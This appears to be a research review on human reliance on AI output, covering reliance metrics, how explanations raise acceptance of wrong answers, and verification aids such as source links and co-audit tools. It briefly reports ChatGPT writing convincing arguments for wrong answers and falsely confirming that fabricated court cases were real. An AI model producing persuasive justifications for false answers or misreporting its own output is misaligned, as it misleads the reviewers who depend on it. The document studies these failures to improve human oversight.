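Suppose a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions about medication. On 20, the doctor's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. The doctor switches to the AI's answer on 12 of these, so relative AI reliance is 60%. On another 10, the doctor's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. The doctor keeps the first answer on 7 of these, so relative self-reliance is 70%. The doctor and the AI agree from the start on the remaining 70, which count towards neither measure because agreement does not show whether the doctor relied on the AI.

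Researchers need to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance because a design can improve one while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

Neither measure fits generated text very well. A doctor who writes a reply before seeing the draft has already done the work the tool was meant to save. Writing first also protects against anchoring, so people may rely on the AI less in the experiment than in a product that shows the draft immediately. Schemmer and colleagues also leave out cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong at first but the person ends up right, which they regard as collaboration. But a doctor who rewrites a bad draft into a reply better than either first attempt is doing what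 a reviewer should.

Calibration needs its own measure, such as mean squared calibration error. To calculate it, evaluators group judgements by stated confidence, square the gap between confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the squares, weighted by group size. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure of 50 judgements and right on 40 of them (80%), and 60% sure of another 50 and right on 30 (60%). The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is half of 0.01, or 0.005. A low error does not mean that the doctor reviews well. If 10% of drafts are wrong, a doctor who approves every draft with 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero but catches none of the wrong drafts.

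Researchers have not settled on a common set of measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Sixteen of these studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and 9 reported relative self-reliance. In the worked example, a researcher who reported overreliance but not underreliance would overlook design B's 72 false alarms and prefer it.

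Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a judgement both before and after the AI's advice, 20 used lay participants or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most tasks had a fixed right answer, and Raees and Papangelis describe measures for generative output as highly underexplored. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching answers, so the wider literature is probably weaker than these 22.

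### Revealing the answer and the explanation in stages

Asking participants for a judgement at each step can also separate the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students solve up to 16 visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students picked an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a few lines of reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles.

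| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI support | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate but not more confident, while the explanation raised only their confidence. When the AI was wrong, students were right about 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation, so the explanation did not help them recover from the AI's mistakes.

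However, the experiment had only 27 students, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Students also always saw the explanation last, after they had committed to an answer twice, and it might have influenced them more if it had appeared alongside the AI's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles, and a current model would probably explain them better.

*The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports a simpler before-and-after comparison. Participants labelled news articles, saw a GPT model's label and explanation together, and could then revise their own labels. Overall agreement with the reference labels rose only slightly, from 47% to about 50%, but it rose from 68% to 76% when the model's label fully matched the reference and fell from 26% to 18% when it fully diverged. Because participants saw the label and explanation together, the design cannot show which of them led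 participants to change their labels.

Cohen and colleagues followed their staged experiment with two in which each person saw only one kind of support. In the first, 100 students attempted 10 of the visual puzzles. Four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option, and the remaining students had no AI. Students without AI got 24.6% right, while the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly from one another.

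In the other experiment, 80 students answered verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, after being shown answers from ChatGPT-5. Here the model's written explanations helped a great deal. Students who saw them got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for the answer alone, 55.5% for explanations by human experts and 47.0% for probabilities. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from AI errors, so one set may be a copying mistake. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI's answer by itself helped or hurt.

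### Error rates in the test and in use

In both of these experiments, Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they picked test items on which it was right half the time. Researchers do this because a realistic error rate would give them too few errors to study, but the rate they choose can determine which design performs best.

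In the visual puzzles, students with written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students with probabilities accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The AI was right 60% of the time, and at that rate students with probabilities had the higher overall accuracy, 60.5% against 57.0%. If the AI were right 95% of the time and students behaved the same way, those with written explanations would lead by 81% to 74%. The differences in acceptance and correction rates were not statistically significant, but the same calculation can be applied to any pair of designs. On the LSAT questions, students with written explanations beat the AI's 60%, but if they responded in the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 87%, which is lower than the AI's score alone.

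People also behave differently when errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images, without AI. When 10% of the images showed such cells, students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though they knew the proportion. As the cells became more common, students missed a smaller share and raised more false alarms. At 10%, a majority vote of seven people missed a larger share than individuals did, because most people were making the same mistake. If reviewers of generated text react the same way, a test in which half the drafts are wrong will overstate the share of errors they catch at work.

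Even if the rates of caught errors and false alarms stay constant, the share of rejections that are justified depends on how many outputs are wrong. Under design A, 44% of rejected outputs are wrong. If 100 of the 200 outputs had been wrong, the same rates would have given 70 caught errors and 10 false alarms, so 88% of rejections would have been justified. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. If a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have cancer.

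The detection rate also depends on the size of the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so a test that plants only glaring errors will produce a high detection rate.

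The best remedy is to include a realistic share and mix of errors and to use enough items or reviewers to measure them. If that is impractical, researchers can at least report results separately for right and wrong outputs, as Cohen and colleagues do, so that readers can recalculate the results for their own error rate.

### Other ways a test can mislead

Many researchers ask people how much they trust a system, which is much easier than recording what they do with its mistakes. But stated trust is only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and willingness to rely on the AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, and so accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. The advice people follow may also be wrong, so a high trust score is even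 weaker evidence of appropriate reliance.

A weak comparison condition can make almost any feature look useful. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw the answer with a heatmap were more than twice as accurate as students working alone, but those who saw the answer without a heatmap did about as well. Without that answer-only group, the study could have credited the heatmap with the whole gain. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also includes an answer-only group, so readers can tell that explanations increased reliance mainly on wrong predictions.

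Groups may also differ in more than the feature being tested. In the visual-puzzle comparison, the written explanations came with Claude's answers, while the heatmaps and probabilities came with DCNet's. Any difference between the groups could come from the format or from the kinds of mistakes each model makes. The clinic would have the same problem if only the doctors with the lock saw the medication list, since any improvement might come from the list rather than the lock. A fairer test would show the list beside every draft in both groups and lock the button in only one.

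Most experiments also last a single session. Participants in Benk and Miller's study judged 20 word sets in about 35 minutes. Even in that time, people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds between the first ten sets and the last ten. A doctor who has used the tool for a year might have a different threshold again, which a single-session experiment cannot measure.

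### People and AI together, on average

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

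Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, reviewing gets harder as models improve, because the reviewer is more often the weaker of the two.

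Tasks that involved choosing between options showed a loss (*g* = −0.27), while those that involved creating content showed a small gain (*g* = 0.19) that could have been due to chance. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Most of the AI systems were not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss did not appear when the analysis included only studies from 2022–23.

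A newer analysis, which covers only generative AI, also found this loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35). The uncertainty ranges overlap with those from 2024, so the loss has not clearly grown.

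Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other experiments could show that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits over people working alone, which may mean that some experiments with disappointing results were never published.

In the comparison with people alone, gains were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the task had better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The average loss does not show that organisations should drop human review. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still stop the rare output that would do serious harm, and a pooled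 score does not weigh errors by their consequences.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a higher benchmark than the better of the two alone. It uses the best result anyone could get by optimally combining the person's first judgement with the AI's recommendation. The visual puzzles give a rough idea of the gap. Students who saw the AI's probabilities got 60.5% right. Cohen and colleagues then applied a simple rule to the same students' answers, taking the AI's choice when its top probability was clearly ahead of the next and keeping the student's answer otherwise. This raised accuracy to 69.5%, though nobody has yet tried the rule on a new group of students.

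## What explanations do to reviewers' reliance

In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, written explanations helped students recover from an AI's mistakes on law school admission questions but not on visual puzzles. Results from other studies mostly resemble those from the puzzles. Explanations tend to make people more willing to accept an answer, but they help people notice a wrong answer only under certain conditions.

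### Explaining the answer or explaining the model

Suppose the clinic's tool tells the patient on warfarin that she can take ibuprofen, and adds that ibuprofen reduces inflammation and that food protects the stomach. These are reasons to accept the answer. Another kind of explanation would show how the model produced it, for example that the word "knee" strongly affected the draft and the medication list hardly affected it. That would alarm the doctor, whereas the first explanation reads well and contains no obvious mistake.

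Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, study the kind of explanation that chatbots supply by default, without assuming that it describes the model's processing. An explanation is called faithful if it matches that processing and plausible if people find it coherent and understandable. It can be readable and persuasive without being faithful (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). Researchers can probe the model's processing, for instance by deleting a word from the input and measuring how the output changes, but a reviewer who sees only the finished text cannot.

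Many people mistake an explanation that supports an answer for an account of how the model reached it. Nine of the 16 people whom Kim and colleagues watched using ChatGPT thought its responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because it showed step-by-step working, others because it gave citations. A participant who knew the technology well disagreed, saying that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

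A wrong answer can easily come with a good explanation. To prepare its test materials, the team asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced arguments for both, and they resembled what it wrote when simply asked the question. Developers often train models on the responses people prefer, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, whether or not the answer is right.

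### What people did with ChatGPT

The 16 participants each answered three questions with ChatGPT (GPT-4o, in June 2024) while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13, and in the remaining case it did not answer. Participants agreed with 33 of the 34 right answers and 9 of the 13 wrong ones. They were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted (6.15 out of 7) as in the right ones (5.97).

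Participants then repeated the questions using follow-up prompts, such as requests for a step-by-step explanation or for sources. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, and in two of those ChatGPT had switched to the right answer. Yet the prompts raised participants' confidence in their answers in 19 cases and lowered it in 8.

Checking sources was more useful. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. One question concerned grains of rice that double on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer noticed the mistake after checking the sources. But participants accepted wrong answers in 4 of the 30 cases where they checked sources.

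### The controlled experiment

To separate these effects, Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The questions came from books of surprising facts, and fewer than half of a pilot group had answered any given question correctly.

Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once. The explanations came from ChatGPT and the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The links were real and mostly led to accurate, relevant pages.

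| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Wanted to ask more when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 4.92 | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 5.47 | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 5.43 | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 5.61 | 25.6% |

The d′ values, calculated from the two columns before them, are low because the true answers to the questions were surprising, so people found the wrong ones more believable.

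Explanations led people to follow Theta more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. For right answers without sources, an explanation multiplied the odds of following Theta by about 1.8 (β = 0.60, standard error 0.19, p = .002). When Theta explained its answer, people rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong, so the ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Explanations also more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, even when Theta was wrong.

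Providing sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10, a statistically significant difference in effect (β = −0.83, p = .002). But adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up from 68.2% to 76.9%.

Which of these two displays is better depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and people got 52.6% of questions right with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would get 71.3% with sources alone and 77.1% with both. Adding the explanation would raise the average score, but people would also accept more of the AI's errors.

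Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where sources were available. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. This comparison was not randomised, and people who click may be more careful in general. In the think-aloud study, where a researcher was watching, people clicked far more often (63.8%), so a supervised trial may overstate how much checking people do at work.

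### Contradictions inside an explanation

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One supported the answer "yes" to the question of whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People followed the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time and the consistent ones 83.3% of the time (p = .002).

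This suggests that a visible contradiction helps people catch an error, but the evidence is weaker than it is for sources. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions, which occurred naturally in ChatGPT's text, so the contradictions always came with the same three questions. Those questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. For example, one explanation said that the platypus is the only mammal that does not give birth to live young and then mentioned that echidnas don't either, but some participants may already have known about echidnas. A stronger test would show the same wrong answer with and without a contradiction.

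Even when the contradiction was within a single paragraph, people accepted the wrong answer about seven times in ten. They would probably miss more contradictions in a long report. Newer models may also contradict themselves less often, which would give reviewers fewer of these clues.

### Persuasive wording

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw one in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording.

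The type of explanation affected how often people followed the AI (p = .03) but not how often they were right (p = .44). Only the neutral explanations made people rely on the AI significantly more than the prediction alone did. The mildly persuasive ones came close, while the extreme ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, had less effect and slowed people down. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which may be why accuracy did not improve.

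Explanations can therefore increase reliance without being written to persuade. The neutral explanations were generated by simply asking why the model had made its prediction. They also contained little new information, since GPT-4o worked from a description of the same person that participants could read about in the table.

### Explaining uncertainty

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining why a model is unsure, instead of why it is right, could avoid this problem. In the study, 208 people each assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The AI, a fairly small open model called Qwen2.5-14B, was wrong on half of the claims. For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

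Everyone saw the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents with a click. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the uncertainty. The researchers produced the uncertainty explanations with a method from *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). It finds passages where the claim and the evidence agree or conflict, and has the model describe how these affect its certainty.

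| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts. If choosing to do more research counts as rejecting a verdict, they were also about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. People who saw uncertainty explanations used the AI slightly less, whether the verdict was right or wrong. If this is a real effect, it looks more like general caution than better detection of wrong verdicts.

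The uncertainty explanations could be hard to follow. For a claim that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build, part of the explanation was that "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim, and that this lowered the model's certainty. The verdict explanation for the same claim was much easier to check: a well-placed windmill could repay the energy in three years or less. In the paper that introduced the method, raters found its explanations more helpful and informative than those from a simpler prompt, but such ratings do not show whether people will catch more errors.

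Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence at hand. They may be right, but their result is also compatible with Kim and colleagues' result. In their study, verdict explanations raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4.0 points over no explanation, and the comparable rise in the Theta experiment was 4.6 points. With about 70 people per group, Warren and colleagues' study could easily have missed an effect of that size. It also had no group without evidence, so it cannot show how much the evidence helped.

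Explanations made participants less likely to open all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% opened every evidence document, compared with 55% of those who saw uncertainty explanations and 57% of those who saw verdict explanations. Some who skipped documents may have found what they needed in the explanation, but a reviewer who reads only the model's summary of the evidence will not see what the model left out.

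### Agreement that carries no information

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* looks like an exception, since explanations improved appropriate reliance, with gains of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right 75% of the time. The study used GPT-5.1, a newer model than those above.

With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without. They were no better at spotting mistakes, but their results still improved because three out of four recommendations were correct.

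The study also tested showing people two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications, as well as the overall advice. When the two assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

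The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, even though it did not make the advice more likely to be correct. Both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. A doctor who asks a chatbot to double-check its own draft could be misled in the same way.

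According to the paper, a likely reason error detection did not improve is that the explanations and separate assessments showed how the system had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. Participants already had the photographs and specifications on the screen.

### The case for explanations

Explanations also make people less likely to reject good advice. In the Theta experiment, people rejected 32.8% of correct answers with neither an explanation nor sources, and 21.8% of those with an explanation alone. Several participants said that a one-sentence answer was too hard to trust. If a tool is far more accurate than its users, an organisation may reasonably accept a few more missed errors in exchange for fewer rejected correct answers, provided that those errors do little harm.

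Professionals also need reasons they can use in their work. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue that most technical explanation methods serve developers and auditors, who want to know how an algorithm reached its output. A nurse is more likely to ask why a recommendation makes sense for a particular patient. Meske and colleagues propose "Explanatory AI", in which a generative model answers that question in plain terms and adapts the answer to the person's expertise, language and available time.

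The proposal has ten design principles, based on earlier research and on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The nursing staff asked for concrete examples and explanations that sound like a colleague's advice. According to field notes, people often skip long texts and read only the first sentence. One mock-up, for wound care, has a button for immediate help and another for the reasons behind a treatment.

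These interviews are good evidence of what busy staff will read, but not of whether they will catch errors. Several of the qualities staff asked for could make a wrong recommendation more convincing. According to the notes, some staff also felt more confident after a short, confident explanation, even when they did not fully understand the system's logic. In the Theta experiment, explanations made people more confident in wrong answers too.

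Meske and colleagues recognise this danger. They insist that an explanation must not only make sense to the user but also be true, match accepted professional knowledge, and agree with the sources or model it is supposed to represent. A system may leave out detail but must not invent a reason. If it cannot verify an explanation, it should normally withhold or flag it, and in high-stakes settings a person should confirm before anyone acts. Another mock-up shows a warning that two drugs together increase the risk of bleeding, along with a check against a drug database and the patient's latest clotting test.

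That database check would probably prevent more errors than the friendly wording. But software that could reliably recognise a false explanation could often correct the answer too, so the reviewer matters most when the software fails.

The principles can also conflict. Under one, designers leave uncertainty measures off the initial screen unless the user asks for them, but under another, they show uncertainty more explicitly as the stakes rise. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden caveat may be the one a practitioner needs, and that simplifying explanations for novices is risky because novices are the least able to notice what is missing. They leave designers to decide how to balance these concerns. No users have evaluated the mock-ups, so there is no evidence yet that adapted explanations lead people to accept fewer wrong recommendations than a fixed explanation or an answer with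 no explanation.

### When an explanation exposes an error

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error if it makes a claim that the reviewer can check and that would be false or contradictory when the answer is wrong. The Brazil explanation met this condition, because anyone who compared the two populations could see that the answer was wrong. The written explanations for the law school admission questions probably met it too, since each question contains the facts needed to test an argument about it. This may be why they helped.

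The clinic's explanation was that ibuprofen reduces inflammation. This is true, but the doctor could confirm it without learning that the drug was dangerous for this patient, who takes blood thinners. If the tool had written, "This is suitable because she takes no blood thinners," the explanation would have been just as fluent and the advice just as wrong, but the doctor could have found the mistake by checking the medication list. A designer could require every draft about medication to state the facts about the patient on which its advice depends.

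The doctor would still need to look at the list, and the unopened evidence documents suggest that an explanation can make this less likely. Designers have tried to counter this by using interactive displays to make reasoning easier to inspect, and by showing evidence without a verdict. Randomly assigning checkable and uncheckable explanations to the same wrong answers would test the condition directly, but none of the experiments above did this.

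## Tools that help people check an output

Verification support is any tool or display that makes it easier to check an answer against something else. To catch the clinic's mistake about ibuprofen, for example, the doctor has to open the medication list and find the warfarin, and a link from the draft to the list would make this easier. An explanation, by contrast, gives reasons to accept the answer.

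The effort needed to check an output matters because people are willing to do only a limited amount of checking. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. Some said they didn't check because they used AI to save time. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious, which would miss errors that look ordinary. Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know how to check quickly.

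### The steps of a check

To check a statement, a reviewer has to find a claim that could be wrong, find something to compare it with, compare the two, and decide what to do.

| Step | In the clinic | What makes it cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Find the claim | Notice that "you can take ibuprofen" depends on her other drugs | Splitting the text into separate claims |
| Find what to compare it with | Locate warfarin in a list of fourteen drugs | Links to source passages, or a search that retrieves them |
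| Compare | Work out whether the two drugs are safe together | Claim and source side by side; intermediate results of a calculation |
| Decide | Send, correct or discard the draft | Labels such as "supported" or "contradicted" |

Tools that help with the first three steps leave the fourth, the judgement, to the reviewer. A label that supplies that judgement is often a second AI output, which can also be wrong. Most explanations also influence the judgement, because they support one decision.

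### Co-audit

Gordon and colleagues introduced the term co-audit in 2023 for any tool-assisted way of checking AI output, whether or not the tool itself uses AI. Their main examples are two Microsoft prototypes that help spreadsheet users check generated Python code without reading it.

Grounded abstraction matching translates model-written code back into plain instructions. Suppose a user asks for average monthly sales and the model writes code that divides the sales column by 12. The tool shows this as two steps, creating a new column and filling it with sales divided by 12. If the sales column already holds monthly figures, the user can see the mistake and edit the step.

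The second, ColDeco, breaks a calculation into helper columns, each with a plain description, and groups the rows by how the program handled them. In the paper's example, a program is meant to produce people's initials from their first, middle and last names. ColDeco separates the rows that received initials from those where the program wrongly returned a missing value. The user can look at a few rows from each group instead of the whole table, then use the helper columns to find where the calculation went wrong.

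The paper also sets out ten design principles. The first is not to rely on a language model to audit itself. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real, received the false answer that they were, and was later fined by a judge. The other nine advise designers to:

- cite reliable sources
- link parts of the output to the prompt or source document
- direct attention to the likeliest errors
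- use visuals as well as text
- let users choose between several options
- teach users to write better prompts
- involve a second person
- reuse tools made for checking human work
- make sure that the tool repays the time people spend on it each week

These principles came from discussions during and after a workshop, so they are hypotheses about what helps. Gordon and colleagues also warn that people may trust a co-audit tool too much, or ignore it if using it takes too much effort.

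### Checking an analysis without reading the code

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well people can check a data analysis from a plain description of its methods and results, without seeing the code. Ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming experience reviewed eight analyses of a fictional TV company's sales. Llama 3.1 70B had written and run the code for these analyses. Participants saw repeated warnings in the survey that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus.

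Participants still missed serious flaws, many of which took no technical knowledge to spot. In one task, the AI was meant to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed this. Most also missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays.

In a second survey, 18 people saw the descriptions broken into clear steps, half of them with two alternatives for each step. On the pricing task, eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. The steps alone made no substantial difference to whether people noticed any other flaw, and alternatives helped on only some tasks. With groups this small, even the pricing result could be due to chance.

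Clear steps help a reviewer find a claim but give them nothing to compare it with. One participant, a chief marketing officer, complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". A table of predicted sales at each price might have helped more, since a table with only one row would have exposed the flaw. Every analysis in the surveys contained at least one flaw, so the surveys cannot show how often people would reject a sound analysis.

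### Linking a summary to its source

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes a display that links phrases in a generated summary to passages in the source. One example is a GPT-4 summary of a patient's medical note. According to the summary, the doctor requested tests to monitor the patient's cholesterol and additional tests to monitor her blood pressure. The note includes a request for new cholesterol values, but its only comments under "Hypertension" are that the condition is stable and that current treatment should continue.

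If the patient checks this summary without links, she may never question the phrase about blood pressure, because it looks as plausible as the true one before it. If she does question it, she has to search a note of perhaps 300 words, full of abbreviations, and know that hypertension means high blood pressure. She might also stop at the line requesting cholesterol values and assume that it covers both tests.

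With links, the display highlights the line about hypertension when she moves the pointer over the phrase. She still has to notice that the line mentions no tests, but she only has to read that line instead of the whole note.

In the experiment, 20 people each answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, two with links and two without. They answered correctly 70% of the time with links (28 of 40 answers) and 12.5% without (5 of 40). They took an average of 1.8 minutes with links and 2.9 without. Their confidence did not differ significantly, even though most of their answers without links were wrong. With summaries that experts had verified, they answered correctly 90% of the time with links and 75% without, a difference that could be chance (p = .08).

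The size of the first effect is partly due to how the test was designed. Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote questions that required people to notice a disagreement between the summary and the note, so anyone who trusted the summary was likely to fail. Each question also pointed people towards the part that mattered, whereas a reviewer at work must decide which phrases to check.

The links can be wrong too, since GPT-4 generated them. Clinicians judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off and 12 incorrect. A wrong link could make an unsupported claim look supported. Having experts correct everything first is slow, as they took 10 to 25 minutes to validate each summary and its links.

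The display could also reveal omissions. Holding down a key highlights every passage in the note that the summary covers, so any unhighlighted passage was probably left out. The experiment did not measure whether readers found omissions this way.

### Passages compared with explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared verification support with explanations. They had 162 people check 15 answers to questions about three news articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

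| Support | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | d′ | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 45.8 |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 33.0 |
| Explanation | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 25.4 |

People with passages caught about as many errors as those with the full article and took roughly a quarter less time. People with explanations were faster still but caught only about half as many errors. The error figures and d′ are approximate, calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates in the paper.

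The similar d′ values suggest that the groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly either. If only 5 answers in 100 were wrong and people behaved the same way, those with passages would catch 4 errors and reject about 15 correct answers. Those with explanations would catch 2 errors and reject about 2 correct answers. Passages would therefore be the better choice only where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary rejection.

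The study's setup made the explanations unfairly persuasive. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes produced arguments against a wrong answer. An AI instructed to assess the answers impartially might have helped people more.

However, accuracy was lower with passages than with the full text for answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as its main finding, though this difference could be chance (p = .08). People shown passages also rejected more of these answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm them.

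Irons and colleagues relate their results to older research on automation, which found that automating the search for information usually helps people, while automating the decision makes them worse at catching errors. An earlier fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), fits this pattern. When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who relied on it did worse than chance, while people with retrieved passages judged 54% of the same claims correctly. In the Theta experiment, clickable sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers, although most people never clicked on one.

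### Evidence spread over many documents

Links are less useful when a summary draws on dozens of documents, because the reviewer may not know which ones matter. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that arranges the documents on a two-dimensional canvas. The display also splits each summary sentence into claims, and a language model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence.

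One example sentence says that Hurricane Harvey intensified rapidly over warm water and came ashore as a Category 5 storm. One source supports the first claim, but another reports that the storm was Category 4 at landfall. Labelling the two claims separately keeps readers from trusting the false one because the other is true.

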